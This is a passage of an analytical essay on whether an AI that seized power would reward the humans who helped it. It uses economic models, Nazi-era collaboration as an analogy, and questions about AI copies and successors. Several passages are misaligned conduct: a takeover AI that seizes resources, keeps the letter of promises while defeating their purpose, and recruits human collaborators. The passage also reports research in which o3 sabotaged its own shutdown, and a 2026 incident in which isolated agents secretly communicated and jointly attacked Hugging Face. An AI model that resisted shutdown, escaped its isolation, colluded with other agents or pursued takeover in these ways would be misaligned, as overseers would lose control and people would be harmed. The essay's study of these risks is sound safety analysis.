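Patience stops helping, however, if the AI can work the mines itself. Suppose its machines keep production going after the seizure, so the remainder is 8. Seizing everything now gains the AI 6 in the first period and another 4 in every later period. No discount factor below 1 makes taxing the better choice, and a more patient AI gains even more from seizure. Thompson excludes this possibility by assuming that the tax always brings in more than the remainder.

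He defends the assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from dividing work even if one is better at all of it. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc but still leave the mining to them because its processors have something more valuable to do. That argument works as long as people take up few resources the AI could use. But they occupy land and use energy, and the AI could use both to build more processors. Mohseni points out that Noah Smith, an economics writer who argues that comparative advantage may keep people in well-paid work, allows for this exception. Smith accepts that if energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

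Even if Thompson's assumption holds, his model is less reassuring for collaborators than for people in general. The AI never buys zinc because taxing always brings in more, so in the first period it would break any promise to pay the market price. People are better off than under seizure only because the AI leaves them enough to keep them working, and it has the same reason to do this for those who resisted it as for those who helped. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI that owned people would feed them, educate them and give them medical care for as long as this increased what it could extract from them.

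He does give one reason for such an AI to make promises and keep them. It might limit itself to a fixed tax schedule, or to due process before it takes anything, because people who expect to keep part of their output produce more. This could protect a collaborator who ran a productive mine, but not one who had supplied a password before the victory and now lived on a pension. Stopping the pension would not reduce zinc production unless it scared the miners into working less.

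### Payment in advance for later work

In another of Thompson's models, the AI has no interest in the future of the mines and has only one chance to take what people have. If they have already produced a large amount of zinc, it steals all of it, so they produce only what they need for themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that hasn't been mined, so it must either ignore them or pay them in advance to mine more. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

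Suppose the trade is worth 6 to the AI when the zinc arrives, and the AI could gain 3 by leaving people alone and using its time elsewhere. It will pay in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 3/6, or 0.5. People deliver the zinc in the second stage because the AI would otherwise take what little they have to recover what they owe it.

Collaborators in the bargain for power are in the opposite position, because they work first and the AI then owes them. Thompson's arrangement could help them only if they still had valuable work to offer after the victory. Even then, they would do better to ask for an advance on the next job than to try to collect what the AI already owed them. They would also need to spend the advance quickly, since the AI might take it back after delivery, a possibility the model does not consider.

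More basically, a dominant AI can force people to work. In Thompson's model, people can produce as little as they like, but Germany did not leave the French that choice after 1942. Forced work was also useful. German wartime surveys usually put the productivity of French workers at 80 to 100 percent of the German level, according to Occhino and colleagues, though some of these workers had volunteered. Compulsion also drove many Frenchmen into the resistance, but this would not be a problem for a dominant AI with no resistance to fear. Withholding effort is a better threat when the work requires judgement or invention that an overseer cannot check, but an AI able to take over the world would probably be a good overseer.

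### What people add and what they use

Thompson and Mohseni reach opposite moods from rather similar reasoning. They differ mostly over how long an AI would need people.

Mohseni measures an AI's independence as the fraction of its output that it could produce without people. An AI with an independence of 0.8 would lose the other 0.2 if people stopped cooperating. People, for their part, need a certain share of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI existed. If the AI does not care about them, an exchange can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only when

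1 − independence > the share people need

where the right-hand side is also at least the share it takes to keep people working and their institutions running. If people need a tenth of all resources, there is room for such an exchange until the AI's independence reaches 0.9. Beyond that, what they use up is worth more to the AI than what they add.

The AI's capability does not appear in this condition because a more capable AI gains more from people's cooperation but can also do more without them, in the same proportion. The condition depends instead on how much people can accomplish with their resources. In the version that Mohseni uses for calculations, people who have become ten times as productive need only a tenth of the resources they once had. AI that made people richer could therefore postpone the point at which supporting them was no longer worthwhile, but not beyond the point at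 which the AI became fully independent of them.

People may not get a good exchange even when there is room for one. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions about independence, bargaining power and other factors. The condition for an exchange held in 62.3 percent of them, but people ended up better off than before AI, without any goodwill from the AI, in only 36.8 percent. Mohseni attributes the gap to the AI's bargaining power, which can keep people from getting a share that would have left both sides better off. The percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and don't measure how likely each outcome is.

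Thompson assumes that a tax brings in more than what is left after seizure, which in these terms means that the AI's independence stays fairly low. Mohseni assumes instead that independence rises with capability, as AI learns to do all human work and robots take over the production of chips and power. Neither derives these assumptions. Mohseni grants that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI would still need people.

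One precedent he mentions is the horse. Owners fed and stabled horses for thousands of years because they were useful, but after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, but to stay useful they would have to learn them faster than the AI did.

### Helpers whom anyone could replace

Collaborators would have little advantage over other people in this new market for work. Before the victory, one of them might be the only person able to give the AI access to a place or system it needs. Once the AI controls that place or system, it would no longer need that person's help with access, and they would have to look for work along with everyone else.

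Mohseni's result about replaceable suppliers, which already limits what collaborators can ask for before the AI's victory, therefore matters more afterward. Suppose that the AI still needs people to maintain its power stations, that each technician's work is worth 50 to it, and that each technician would have 2 if the AI did not hire them. If there are more technicians than jobs, they will undercut each other until the pay falls to 2, even if the AI depends completely on the power stations. Mohseni extends the result to groups with different prospects, where an AI that buys from one group still pays no more than the second-worst-off group would have had without a deal.

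Collaborators are likely to be among the worst off. Their neighbours may hate them, and any surviving human authority would want to put them on trial. The AI could count this in their favour, since people with nowhere else to go make dependable servants, but they will also work for very little. A dominant AI can also make the alternative to serving it worse for everyone. If it controls food and housing, it can lower the value of that alternative from 2 to 1.

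A group does better if it controls something that the AI cannot get from anyone else. Mohseni calculates an example in which 5 percent of the population controls the computing hardware and supply chain that the AI depends on. Even if the AI has no goodwill toward them, these people remain better off than before AI until its independence reaches 0.92. The rest of the population needs a good deal of goodwill to remain better off even at much lower levels of independence, although this is partly because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

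This suggests that collaborators should ask to run the chip factories and should recruit everyone else who knows how. But the AI would have good reason to build a second factory so that it depended on them less, and it would first cut the extra reward it had given them for controlling the supply.

Collaborators might also be useful for governing other people. Germany relied on local police and mayors in the countries it occupied because it did not have enough Germans, and an AI that still needed human workers might benefit from human supervisors who understood them. But the AI would not have Germany's staff shortage, since it could make more copies of itself to do the supervising. It would need human intermediaries only as long as people obeyed other people more readily than they obeyed a machine.

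### A very small share

Even if the helpers had become worthless to the AI, it could still reward them. An AI that controlled the Earth's resources, and perhaps those of other planets, could give a few hundred people comfortable lives using a tiny fraction of what it had. Many people find it hard to imagine that it would break its word to save so little.

Mohseni accepts the premise but denies that it settles anything. Economic growth makes people easier to satisfy, but it doesn't give an AI that cares nothing for them a reason to satisfy them. If such an AI neither needs nor fears people, anything it leaves them is a loss to it, so C in the inequality stays above zero however small it becomes.

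It takes some concern for people, therefore, and Mohseni works out how much. Let *a* be the weight that the AI gives to people's welfare, and 1 − *a* the weight that it gives to its own goal. Its capability, *k*, is how much it achieves toward its goal with each unit of resources, and *x* is the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as before AI. Leaving them this share costs the AI *kx* of its own goal. In return people have a welfare of *b*, which Mohseni's scale puts at 0.632. The AI gains by leaving them the share only if *a* × *b* is at least (1 − *a*) × *kx*, which means that

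a ≥ kx / (kx + b)

If people need a tenth of all resources, the weight has to be at least 0.61 when the AI's capability is 10, and at least 0.99 when it is 1,000. A small amount of kindness would be enough for a weak AI, but a powerful one with an insatiable goal would have to care about people almost to the exclusion of everything else, because it could do much more with the resources it gave up.

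Mohseni's bound is for all of humanity, and rewarding a band of helpers would take far fewer resources. He does not calculate how much difference this makes, but his formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose there are 800 helpers in a world of 8 billion people, and the AI has promised each of them a thousand times the share that an ordinary person needs. Together they would receive one hundred-thousandth of all resources. Suppose also that the AI values keeping its promise as highly as the AI in Mohseni's model values the welfare of humanity, so that *b* is still 0.632. The least weight it could give to the promise and still keep it would be as follows.

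| Who receives the share | Capability 10 | Capability 1,000 | Capability 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of humanity (a tenth of resources) | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99999 |
| 800 helpers (a hundred-thousandth) | 0.00016 | 0.016 | 0.94 |

At a capability of 1,000, an AI would reward its helpers if it gave its promise a weight of 0.016, but it would need a weight of 0.99 to look after everyone. The tiny-share objection is therefore much stronger for a small conspiracy than for a treaty with humanity. But once the AI becomes another thousand times as capable, rewarding the helpers takes almost as much weight as looking after everyone did before. As Mohseni warns, these weights also depend on the units used to measure the two sides' payoffs, so no one could look for a value of 0.016 in a real AI.

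The argument depends mostly on the second supposition. An AI that cared about everyone equally would count the welfare of 800 people as a ten-millionth of the welfare of 8 billion. Rewarding so few people would cost less, but the AI would value it proportionately less. At a capability of 1,000, it would need a weight of 0.99 to leave the helpers an ordinary person's share, and a higher weight to make them rich. Rewarding the helpers is therefore cheap only for an AI that cares about them in particular or about its promise to them. General benevolence alone would give an AI no reason to favour them, and an AI with a little of it might reasonably prefer to spend the money on people who had not helped it take over.

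### Goals that an AI could satisfy

This assumes that the AI always has a better use for what it gives away, which might not be true if its goal is bounded. An AI whose goal was to compute a particular number to a billion digits, or to keep one building in good repair, would at some point have almost fully achieved it, and rewarding its helpers would then barely set that goal back.

In Mohseni's formula, this caps *k*. If the value of a further unit of resources stops growing at 10, the required weight stays at 0.61 for humanity and 0.00016 for the 800 helpers, however powerful the AI becomes. Mohseni reran all his combinations of assumptions with goals whose value did not grow with capability. Where people had the least leverage, the typical required weight fell from 0.98 to 0.51. About two in five combinations had required a weight of 0.9 or more in the first run, but none did in the second.

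Goals do not have to be strictly bounded for this to work. If each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before, the result depends on whether the AI's capability grows faster than that value declines. A goal that sounds bounded also does not always behave like one. An AI that wants one building in good repair may want to be very sure of it, and after reaching 99.9 percent certainty it could spend a continent's resources on the last tenth of a percent. But each further unit would add very little, so even a slight attachment to its promise might protect a helper's pension.

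An AI with a bounded goal would give up almost nothing by rewarding its helpers, but that doesn't give it a reason to reward them. If it places no value on its promise, any inconvenience could be enough to make it break that promise, such as the effort of running a pension scheme for people it has no interest in. It might also harm them even if it wants nothing they have. Thompson considers an AI that has no use for people's resources but pollutes their surroundings, and suggests that people could bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer, since he assumes the AI doesn't want what they own.

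Some rewards conflict with the AI's goal even when that goal is easy to satisfy. Mohseni shows this for people who want to keep the power to correct the AI, which no amount of wealth makes a minor concession.

### Whether an AI would spare a little

Writers on AI risk disagree about how a dominant AI would treat people it no longer needs. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2024 that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them, and that people who care only about consumption take few resources to satisfy. Mohseni agrees with Barnett about such people if the AI's goal is bounded. Yudkowsky argued the opposite in an essay that same year, claiming that superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight.

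The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels could let that light through and lose almost nothing. But if the AI's goal is insatiable and it gives no weight to people or promises, it will take that light too, because even a tiny gain is more than nothing. The småll size of the share matters only if the AI has some other reason to leave people alone, in which case a very weak reason may be enough.

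The dispute depends more on what AIs are likely to want than on the size of the universe. Barnett's side has the stronger case if an AI's goals are mostly ones it can fully satisfy, or if training leaves it with some small regard for people, while Yudkowsky's side has the stronger case if an AI ends up with only an open-ended goal. Nobody has observed the goals of a dominant AI. The models show how much the outcome depends on those goals, but they take the goals as given.

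The case for expecting generosity is weaker than the astronomical figures suggest, because a newly dominant AI would not yet have a Sun's worth of energy. It would have the Earth's power stations, mines and factories, and it would need them to build everything else. If its resources doubled every year, each unit it gave away in the first year would leave it with about a thousand fewer units ten years later, so the earliest instalments of the helpers' reward would slow its growth the most. An AI might sensibly postpone the reward until it had more resources. The helpers would then have to survive until that point and trust it for longer.

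The helpers would also need somewhere to live. A pension would be useless on a planet without crops or breathable air, so rewarding a few hundred people would require at least keeping them alive. If the AI had other plans for the Earth's surface, it could build them a small sealed settlement with its own food and power. That might be a tolerable reward for someone who had asked for comfort and safety, but someone who had asked to govern a country would also need territory and a population.

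## Promises of autonomy and goals that conflict with it

Some of Germany's helpers did ask to govern a country. On 30 June 1941, eight days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Yaroslav Stetsko proclaimed a Ukrainian state in Lviv. He belonged to Stepan Bandera's wing of the Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN), a fascist movement. The new state was to cooperate closely with Germany, but its founders had not cleared the proclamation with the Nazi leadership (Rossoliński-Liebe, 2011, *The Act of 30 June 1941, and its 2011 Commemoration in Ukraine*). They meant to force Germany to commit itself, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Proclamation of Ukrainian statehood, 1941*. Germany arrested Bandera on 5 July and took him to Berlin, where it soon held Stetsko too.

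The plan had some basis. *The OUN, the UPA and the Holocaust* (Rudling, 2011) explains that the OUN hoped for the status that Slovakia had gained in 1939 and Croatia in April 1941. Stetsko modelled his text on the Croatian declaration and went further than the Croats in professing loyalty to Hitler. German military intelligence and the circle around the Nazi ideologue Alfred Rosenberg had encouraged him because they wanted a row of buffer states in the East. Hitler and the men closest to him wanted a colony. The OUN helped the Germans willingly, and its militias joined in the pogroms that killed about 4,000 Jews in Lviv between 30 June and 3 July.

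Croats and Ukrainians were both Slavs, and both movements offered Germany a loyal fascist state, but Germany wanted different things from their land. Hitler planned Ukraine's future according to Generalplan Ost, a scheme to colonise Eastern Europe with Germans, and a Ukrainian government would have obstructed it. The comparison is imperfect because the Croats also had Italy as a patron. In March 1944 an OUN negotiator told the SS that a protectorate would have satisfied Ukraine in 1941. He was trying to revive the partnership and had reason to make the old demand sound modest, but if he was right, Germany had refused even a very limited form of self-government.

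Germany held Bandera in relative comfort. He spent two years in a Berlin prison as an "honorary prisoner", then moved to a special barracks for prominent inmates at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, where conditions were comparatively good. Germany released him in autumn 1944, and he resumed his collaboration. Other leaders of his wing had kept serving in German uniform until 1943. Germany therefore kept much of the OUN's help without giving it a state.

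Nazi ideology classed the Dutch as racially pure, along with the Danes, Norwegians and Flemings, so contempt for Slavs cannot explain what happened in the Netherlands. *Anton Musserts verzekeringspolis voor Nederland* (Van den Berg, 2017), a study of Mussert's party and its counterparts in those countries, argues that this classification led Germany to plan a different future for them than the parties it worked with there wanted. Mussert wanted to lead an independent National Socialist Netherlands. Himmler wanted a Germanic empire that would absorb such countries, so the Dutch people's seeming closeness to the Germans weakened their claim to a separate state. After the war, Mussert called his party an insurance policy that would have saved the Dutch from annexation if Hitler had won. He was defending himself, and because Germany lost, his claim was never tested.

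Quisling learned what Hitler was willing to offer before Germany invaded Norway. He met Hitler in December 1939 and proposed a Nordic union that would include England. Hitler did not reject the idea, but he was more interested in Norway's position in the war. Hitler agreed to fund Quisling's party and ordered plans for an invasion.

### What an AI could promise

Germany gave up little by funding a political party or providing a tolerable prison cell, but a Ukrainian or Dutch state would have obstructed its plans. Similarly, an AI could easily grant some rewards to its collaborators, while others would conflict with its goals.

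| Reward | What it costs the AI | What it lets the recipients do against the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Food, air and shelter | Almost nothing, if the AI decides where and how they live |
| Comfort | Somewhat more of the same, plus medical care and amusements | Little more, unless they can save money and buy what they like |
| Status | Almost nothing for a title, more if other people must obey its holder | Little, though a respected figure can rally others |
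| Self-government | Possibly few resources, but also its say over what people do | Organise, keep secrets and make things it has not approved |
| Territory | The land, with its minerals and energy | All of that, with materials to work with |
| A share of space | Little at first, but also everything it could have built there | Grow for a long time where it cannot easily watch them |

The rewards overlap, since someone who receives territory without self-government only owns land. Status can also be risky to grant. Even a state that existed only on paper might have caused Germany trouble, because the OUN's leaders thought their proclamation could rally resistance if Germany turned against them.

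The AI's loss from giving people a share of space is the hardest to estimate. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, and an AI might barely notice the loss of one. But a signal from the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive. If people there began to build something dangerous, the AI would learn of it years late and would need even longer to respond.

Biology has examples of weaker partners that survive on the terms in this table that require least of the stronger side. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. Most of their genes moved into the cell's nucleus, which left the host in control of the mitochondria. Domestic animals depend on people who decide what they eat and when they breed. Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships like these last because the stronger side still needs the weaker one or because it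 controls the weaker side's reproduction. People living alongside a dominant AI on those terms would be the domesticated partner. A collaborator who wanted only safety and good food might accept that, and the AI would have less reason to break a promise to provide them than a promise to leave its helpers free.

### Why freedom can cost more than comfort

In the inequality C ≤ S + P + T + V, the cost of the reward, C, includes both the resources the reward uses and any danger it creates. Suppose that an AI values its whole future at 100 and the resources needed to keep its helpers comfortable at 0.001. If it gives them those resources but also leaves them free, and this creates a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will eventually destroy everything it has, the danger adds 0.1 to C, making it about a hundred times as large.

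By definition, no human institution can stop a dominant AI today. But an AI that expects to last a very long time also has to consider what free people might be able to do later, and small risks add up. A one in ten thousand chance each year becomes a 63 percent chance over ten thousand years.

The greatest danger to the dominant AI would probably come from a rival AI. People would already have built one system powerful enough to take over the world, and a group with its own laboratories might build another. The dominant AI could let people govern everything except computing, much as Hitler wanted only Germans ever to carry arms. How much freedom that left would depend on how much hardware a dangerous AI needed. If a rival needed a vast data centre, the dominant AI could watch for one from above and otherwise leave people alone. If a few ordinary computers were enough, it would have to search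 people's homes, which would leave them little real self-government.

Free people could also resist in simpler ways, by sabotaging power lines or sheltering saboteurs. This would be a nuisance to a secure AI, but a more serious threat to one that had only just won or still depended on a few factories.

They might also use their resources in ways that work against the AI's goal, even if they meant it no harm. An AI that wanted as many wild birds as possible could house its helpers in a tower with little harm to that goal. If it gave them a valley instead, they might clear the woods for farmland and keep cats, which could set back its goal more than giving up the land itself. How they used the valley would matter much less to an AI that wanted paperclips, because it would lose the valley's metal whether they farmed the land or left it alone.

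### People who want to correct the AI

Mohseni works out what it would take for an AI to accept the most threatening human freedom, the power to correct the AI. In this model, people value both consumption and control. The AI's goal is bounded, but people with control may stop the AI from achieving it.

Let *a* be the weight that the AI gives to people's welfare, as before, and *c* the part of their welfare that depends on control. Let *r* be the probability that people with full control would correct the AI, and *g* how far it would otherwise achieve its goal, from 0 to 1. Handing over control is worth *a* × *c* to the AI, because it cares about people to that extent, and costs it (1 − *a*) × *r* × *g*. When the AI has all the bargaining power, people end up better off than before AI only if

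a ≥ rg / (rg + c)

Suppose that control accounts for half of people's welfare and that the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. If people would correct it with a probability of 0.1, it has to give their welfare a weight of at least 0.17 to accept their oversight. If the probability is 0.9, the minimum weight is 0.64. The more effective human oversight is, the more an AI has to care about people to accept it.

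If an AI's goal is bounded, the weight it must place on keeping its promise does not rise with its capability, as it does for an AI with an insatiable goal that has to share its resources. The required weight is still above zero, because an AI that has nearly everything it wants cares little about losing some land but still has reason to guard against people who might undo everything it has achieved.

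Mohseni assumes that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control. People without control are then almost automatically worse off, so the formula is more informative about how much care the AI needs than about whether people really value control this much, and many would not. Someone who betrayed humanity for a pension has already shown how little they value humanity's control over AI, and the AI could satisfy them without accepting any correction. The result applies most strongly to collaborators who want to govern, especially if they expect a say in what the AI does next.

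### Whether harmless people would be left alone

In the forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion beneath it, Barnett (2024) is more optimistic about everyone else. Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them, and compares them with today's hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever obstruct anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. Hardly anyone opposes hunter-gatherers now because they don't have that power.

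One objection is that people kill huge numbers of wild animals by clearing forests and building roads, without having anything against them. Barnett thinks people would fare better than the animals because they can negotiate, trade and make agreements, and because they might use technology to enhance their abilities and keep up with AIs. The second reason fits poorly with the hunter-gatherer comparison, since people who kept up with AIs would no longer be too weak to matter.

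Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the same discussion that being able to negotiate would help people who had less and less to offer. A deal can be better for both sides than a fight even when its terms are dreadful. In Byrnes's extreme case, the AIs offer people a painless death if they do not resist. Barnett replied that people could probably secure a comfortable retirement even in bad scenarios, because AIs would make the economy so much more productive, but conceded that he had not fully defended this.

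Mohseni agrees with Barnett only about AIs with bounded goals and people who care only about consumption. An AI with an insatiable goal might take hunter-gatherers' land no matter how peaceful they were. People who also want to be able to correct the AI still need it to care about them to some extent.

The two arguments are more compatible than their tone suggests. A collaborator who retires to a cottage is like Barnett's hunter-gatherers, while one who asks for a country is more like a hunter-gatherer who wants to run a government. Barnett's example shows why an AI might object to the request for a country.

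### Keeping the letter of a promise

An AI could avoid this danger without openly breaking its promise. Suppose it has promised 800 helpers an island where they can pass any law they like and where none of its machines will ever land. After its victory, it hands over the island and keeps its machines away. But it owns every ship, and it delivers fuel, medicine and spare parts only while the islanders ban computers. They remain free to repeal the ban, so the AI has kept every term of the agreement, but its control over their supplies still lets it decide the one law that matters to it.

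The AI might keep to the letter of a promise while defeating its purpose if others would notice an outright breach, or if it had some attachment to its word but read it literally. Promises of autonomy are easy to evade in this way because nobody can list everything that self-government requires. Germany did this crudely in Norway when it made Quisling minister president but left the power with its own commissioner. A promise of ten tonnes of rice a year leaves much less room for interpretation. The helpers could negotiate a clause about shipping, but the AI could think of far more loopholes than they could.

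An AI would not have to be cheating for this to happen. Mohseni considers an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for people's welfare, such as a score that only partly reflects it. If the AI gives the score a weight of 0.5, but only a fifth of the score responds to people's welfare, it will bargain as if it gave that welfare a weight of about 0.17. An AI that checked only whether the islanders had an elected council might accept a council that had no power to decide anything.

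### Contempt and indifference

Nazi leaders despised the Ukrainians and wanted to absorb the Dutch, and both attitudes worked against self-government. An AI might have no opinion of people at all, and so no wish to humiliate them and no objection to their flying their own flag. It might also have no settlers who needed farmland. If it could achieve its goal without the land its helpers wanted, and could keep them from building a rival, it might let them govern themselves because stopping them was not worth the effort.

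If an AI's goal is insatiable, its indifference could leave its human collaborators worse off than contempt would. Nazi Germany wanted workers from the peoples it despised and had a place in its empire for those it favoured, whereas an AI might need the metal under a town and have no use for the residents.

A closer counterpart to the Dutch case is an AI that cares about people's health and comfort but not about their choices. Such an AI might look after its collaborators very well and still refuse to let them govern themselves because it expected them to do it badly. Whether an AI might respect people's autonomy for its own sake is a separate question.

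An indifferent AI would also find it easier to promise autonomy. Hitler's plans for Ukraine made even a nominal state unwelcome to him, so the OUN's leaders learned within days that they would not get one. An AI with no such aversion could recognise its helpers' state while it needed them and decide later whether to let that state survive.

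## Which copies, successors and subsystems a promise binds

The AI that decides whether to keep a promise may not be quite the same one that made it. Collaborators in Norway had a similar problem, because the Germans who encouraged them often had no control over what Germany did next.

Quisling's patron in Berlin was Rosenberg, who ran the Nazi Party's foreign policy office. The historian Borgersrud's *9 April revised* describes a report in which that office documented its work on Norway from June 1939 to April 1940, including the "political action" that led Quisling to launch a coup on the day Germany invaded. Early German plans had tentatively put Norway under Quisling, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Vidkun Quisling*. But Rosenberg's office could not keep him in power. The king refused to accept him, few Norwegians supported him, and the German authorities dismissed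 his government within a week. On 24 April 1940 Hitler put Josef Terboven, a party leader from Essen, in charge of Norway as Reichskommissar.

Terboven negotiated with the leaders of parliament, who agreed in June to ask the king and his government to resign. In return, as Sørensen explains in his interview with the University of Oslo, Quisling was to have no power in Norway, and a more modest institution would replace Terboven's commissariat. The talks broke down in September. Terboven appointed thirteen councillors with restricted authority to run the ministries. Six of them had been on Quisling's list of ministers in April, according to the Norwegian Government. Hitler later chose Quisling to head a Norwegian government after all.

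The Germans originally meant to hand sovereignty to Quisling's new government in Norway, but in January 1942 Hitler decided to keep the German commissariat. When Quisling became minister president that February, Commissioner Terboven kept the real power. Terboven answered only to Hitler and tried to ignore orders from anyone else. Quisling repeatedly asked Hitler to recall Terboven, without success. In April 1943 Hitler promised Quisling that Norway would regain its independence after the war, although he also wanted to annex the country.

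Rivalry between offices only partly explains Quisling's weakness. Hitler had appointed Terboven and could have dismissed him, so it was also Hitler's choice. Rosenberg lacked the authority to give Quisling what he wanted, and Hitler would not use his. Similarly, the part of an AI that recruited human collaborators might not control their reward, or the part that did might by then have different goals.

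### What counts as one AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a hypothetical case. An AI assistant offers to speed up someone's internet connection, makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AIs built by several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these AIs has connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, others say they stayed within their instructions, and none admits to approving the connection. A human collaborator who tried to collect a promised reward could get much the same response.

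"One AI" can mean an instance, which is a single running copy with its own task and memory. It can also mean all the copies that share a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Or it can mean a whole system, including its shared memory, subordinate agents and perhaps several different models.

Arbel and colleagues think a collection of AI parts should count as one agent if it behaves as if it were pursuing a coherent set of goals. Consciousness doesn't matter for this purpose, and neither do chips and data centres, since a single conversation can move among many of them.

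They use a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why goals matter. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. Suppose instead that both twins are satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to everything Betty does, and may give Betty all her property so that nobody can seize it as compensation. The authorities would have to treat these twins as a single agent and punish both.

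An AI whose copies were like the second pair could make its promises through a copy that owned nothing, then delete that copy after the victory. Any penalty the collaborators had arranged for that copy would be useless. To protect themselves, the collaborators would need control over something the remaining copies valued.

Two copies of an AI may have the same goals without both knowing what one of them has promised, so shared goals don't guarantee that both will keep the promise. Collaborators need to establish whether the AI that eventually controls their reward will know about the promise and have a reason to keep it. They can leave open whether that AI is the same one that made the promise.

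### Copies with the same weights

A copy of an AI can include only its weights, its weights and instructions, or both of those and the full record of its work so far. Suppose one instance promises an engineer a pension, and the AI then starts a thousand more instances from the weights alone. The new instances may all be inclined to act as the first one would, but they have no record of the promise.

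A shared record would solve this if the AI kept one and could trust it. Without a reliable record, the AI would have trouble telling its real helpers from people who falsely claimed to have helped. If only one claimant in ten was genuine, and the AI valued keeping a genuine promise at 5, honouring a claim would be worth only 0.5 on average. The AI would therefore refuse any claim that required resources it valued at 1, though it would have honoured the same claim from a helper it recognised. Secrecy before the victory makes a reliable record less likely, because a careful conspirator writes down as little as possible.

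Even a copy that knows about the promise might not feel bound by it. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it refers to the one who has it. In Arbel and colleagues' example, a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro does not achieve the goal when a friend climbs it. An AI might want promises to be kept, or it might only want to keep the promises it made itself. In the second case, a copy that had never met the engineer could break the promise without acting against its values, depending on whether it took "itself" to mean this instance or every instance with the same weights.

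The same distinction affects practical reasons to pay. Suppose the copy in charge of payments can save 10 for its own project by refusing to pay the pension, but five other copies would each lose 4 because people would stop trusting them. If every copy cares about the total, the one in charge will pay, since refusing would save 10 and lose 20. If it cares only about its own project, it will refuse, because it can ignore most of the lost trust, as a German office could when it broke another office's promise.

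Evidence on how current models regard their copies is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Several models that had already resisted did so more often when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But the warning also made shutdown sound more final, which alone may explain the increase. Even an AI that wants its copies to survive may not want to keep the promises those copies made.

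### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack.

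The other 500 did not necessarily refuse, because agents started and finished at different times. Of the 533 that were active on their shared message board as the attack spread, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Many also helped other agents when this did nothing for their own task, and some risked failing it so that the group could learn something. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the agents did not free ride on one another's work, and calls their behaviour "peer altruism".

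Despite this unity, agents sometimes got in one another's way or came into conflict, and some sent messages putting heavy pressure on others to take risks for the group. One message ended with "please honor commit", apparently a reminder of something its recipient had agreed to do. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that refused to take part at all after it judged another agent's behaviour malicious, so having the same weights as the attackers would not guarantee agreement with them.

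The incident is weak evidence that shared weights produce cooperation. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of a single research model, but the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they cooperated too. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, so they all stood to gain from a general way to cheat. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from their peers. Wijk and colleagues could not separate these causes. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they warn that its analysis may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

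None of this tested whether one copy would keep another's promise to a human. The agents were helping other agents with a problem they shared and had not yet solved. A dominant AI's human collaborators would be asking for what they were promised after they had stopped being useful, and the copies they asked might never have dealt with them.

### More united than Berlin

Still, copies with the same goals could easily be more united than Nazi officials were. Rosenberg and Terboven had their own careers and offices to protect, while copies that cared only about a common result would have no reason to compete for rank. If the copies also shared their records, they could all quickly learn of a promise that one of them had made, which would prevent some of the confusion seen in occupied Norway.

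That unity would help collaborators only if the AI had a reason to reward them, in which case no rival office would block the reward. Otherwise, every copy would decide against rewarding them, and a helper turned away by one copy would gain nothing by appealing to another. Subjects of divided rulers can at least appeal to someone else, as the Popular Self-Aid Organization briefly found in Byelorussia.

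### Successors with other goals

A successor is a later or more capable version of an AI. Unlike a copy, it may not share the earlier version's goals. Its developers may have retrained it, perhaps without knowing of any promises the earlier version had made, or it may have changed itself after escaping their control.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that people should think of a weak AI and the superintelligence it becomes as different persons. Training may have taught the weak AI to talk like an honourable human, and this learned character may still control much of what it does. They expect the character to lose that control as the AI becomes far more capable, so the weak AI could sincerely make a promise that doesn't bind its mature self. They compare this to the way most adults feel no obligation to keep promises they made at age four, but warn against taking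 the comparison too far.

Comparing the earlier AI to a four-year-old probably makes it sound too childish. A four-year-old hardly understands what a promise involves, whereas an AI able to recruit conspirators and plan a seizure of power would understand it well. But understanding a promise doesn't give the AI control over what a much more capable successor will want. The AI might also be wrong about how it will think later, and so mislead its collaborators without lying to them.

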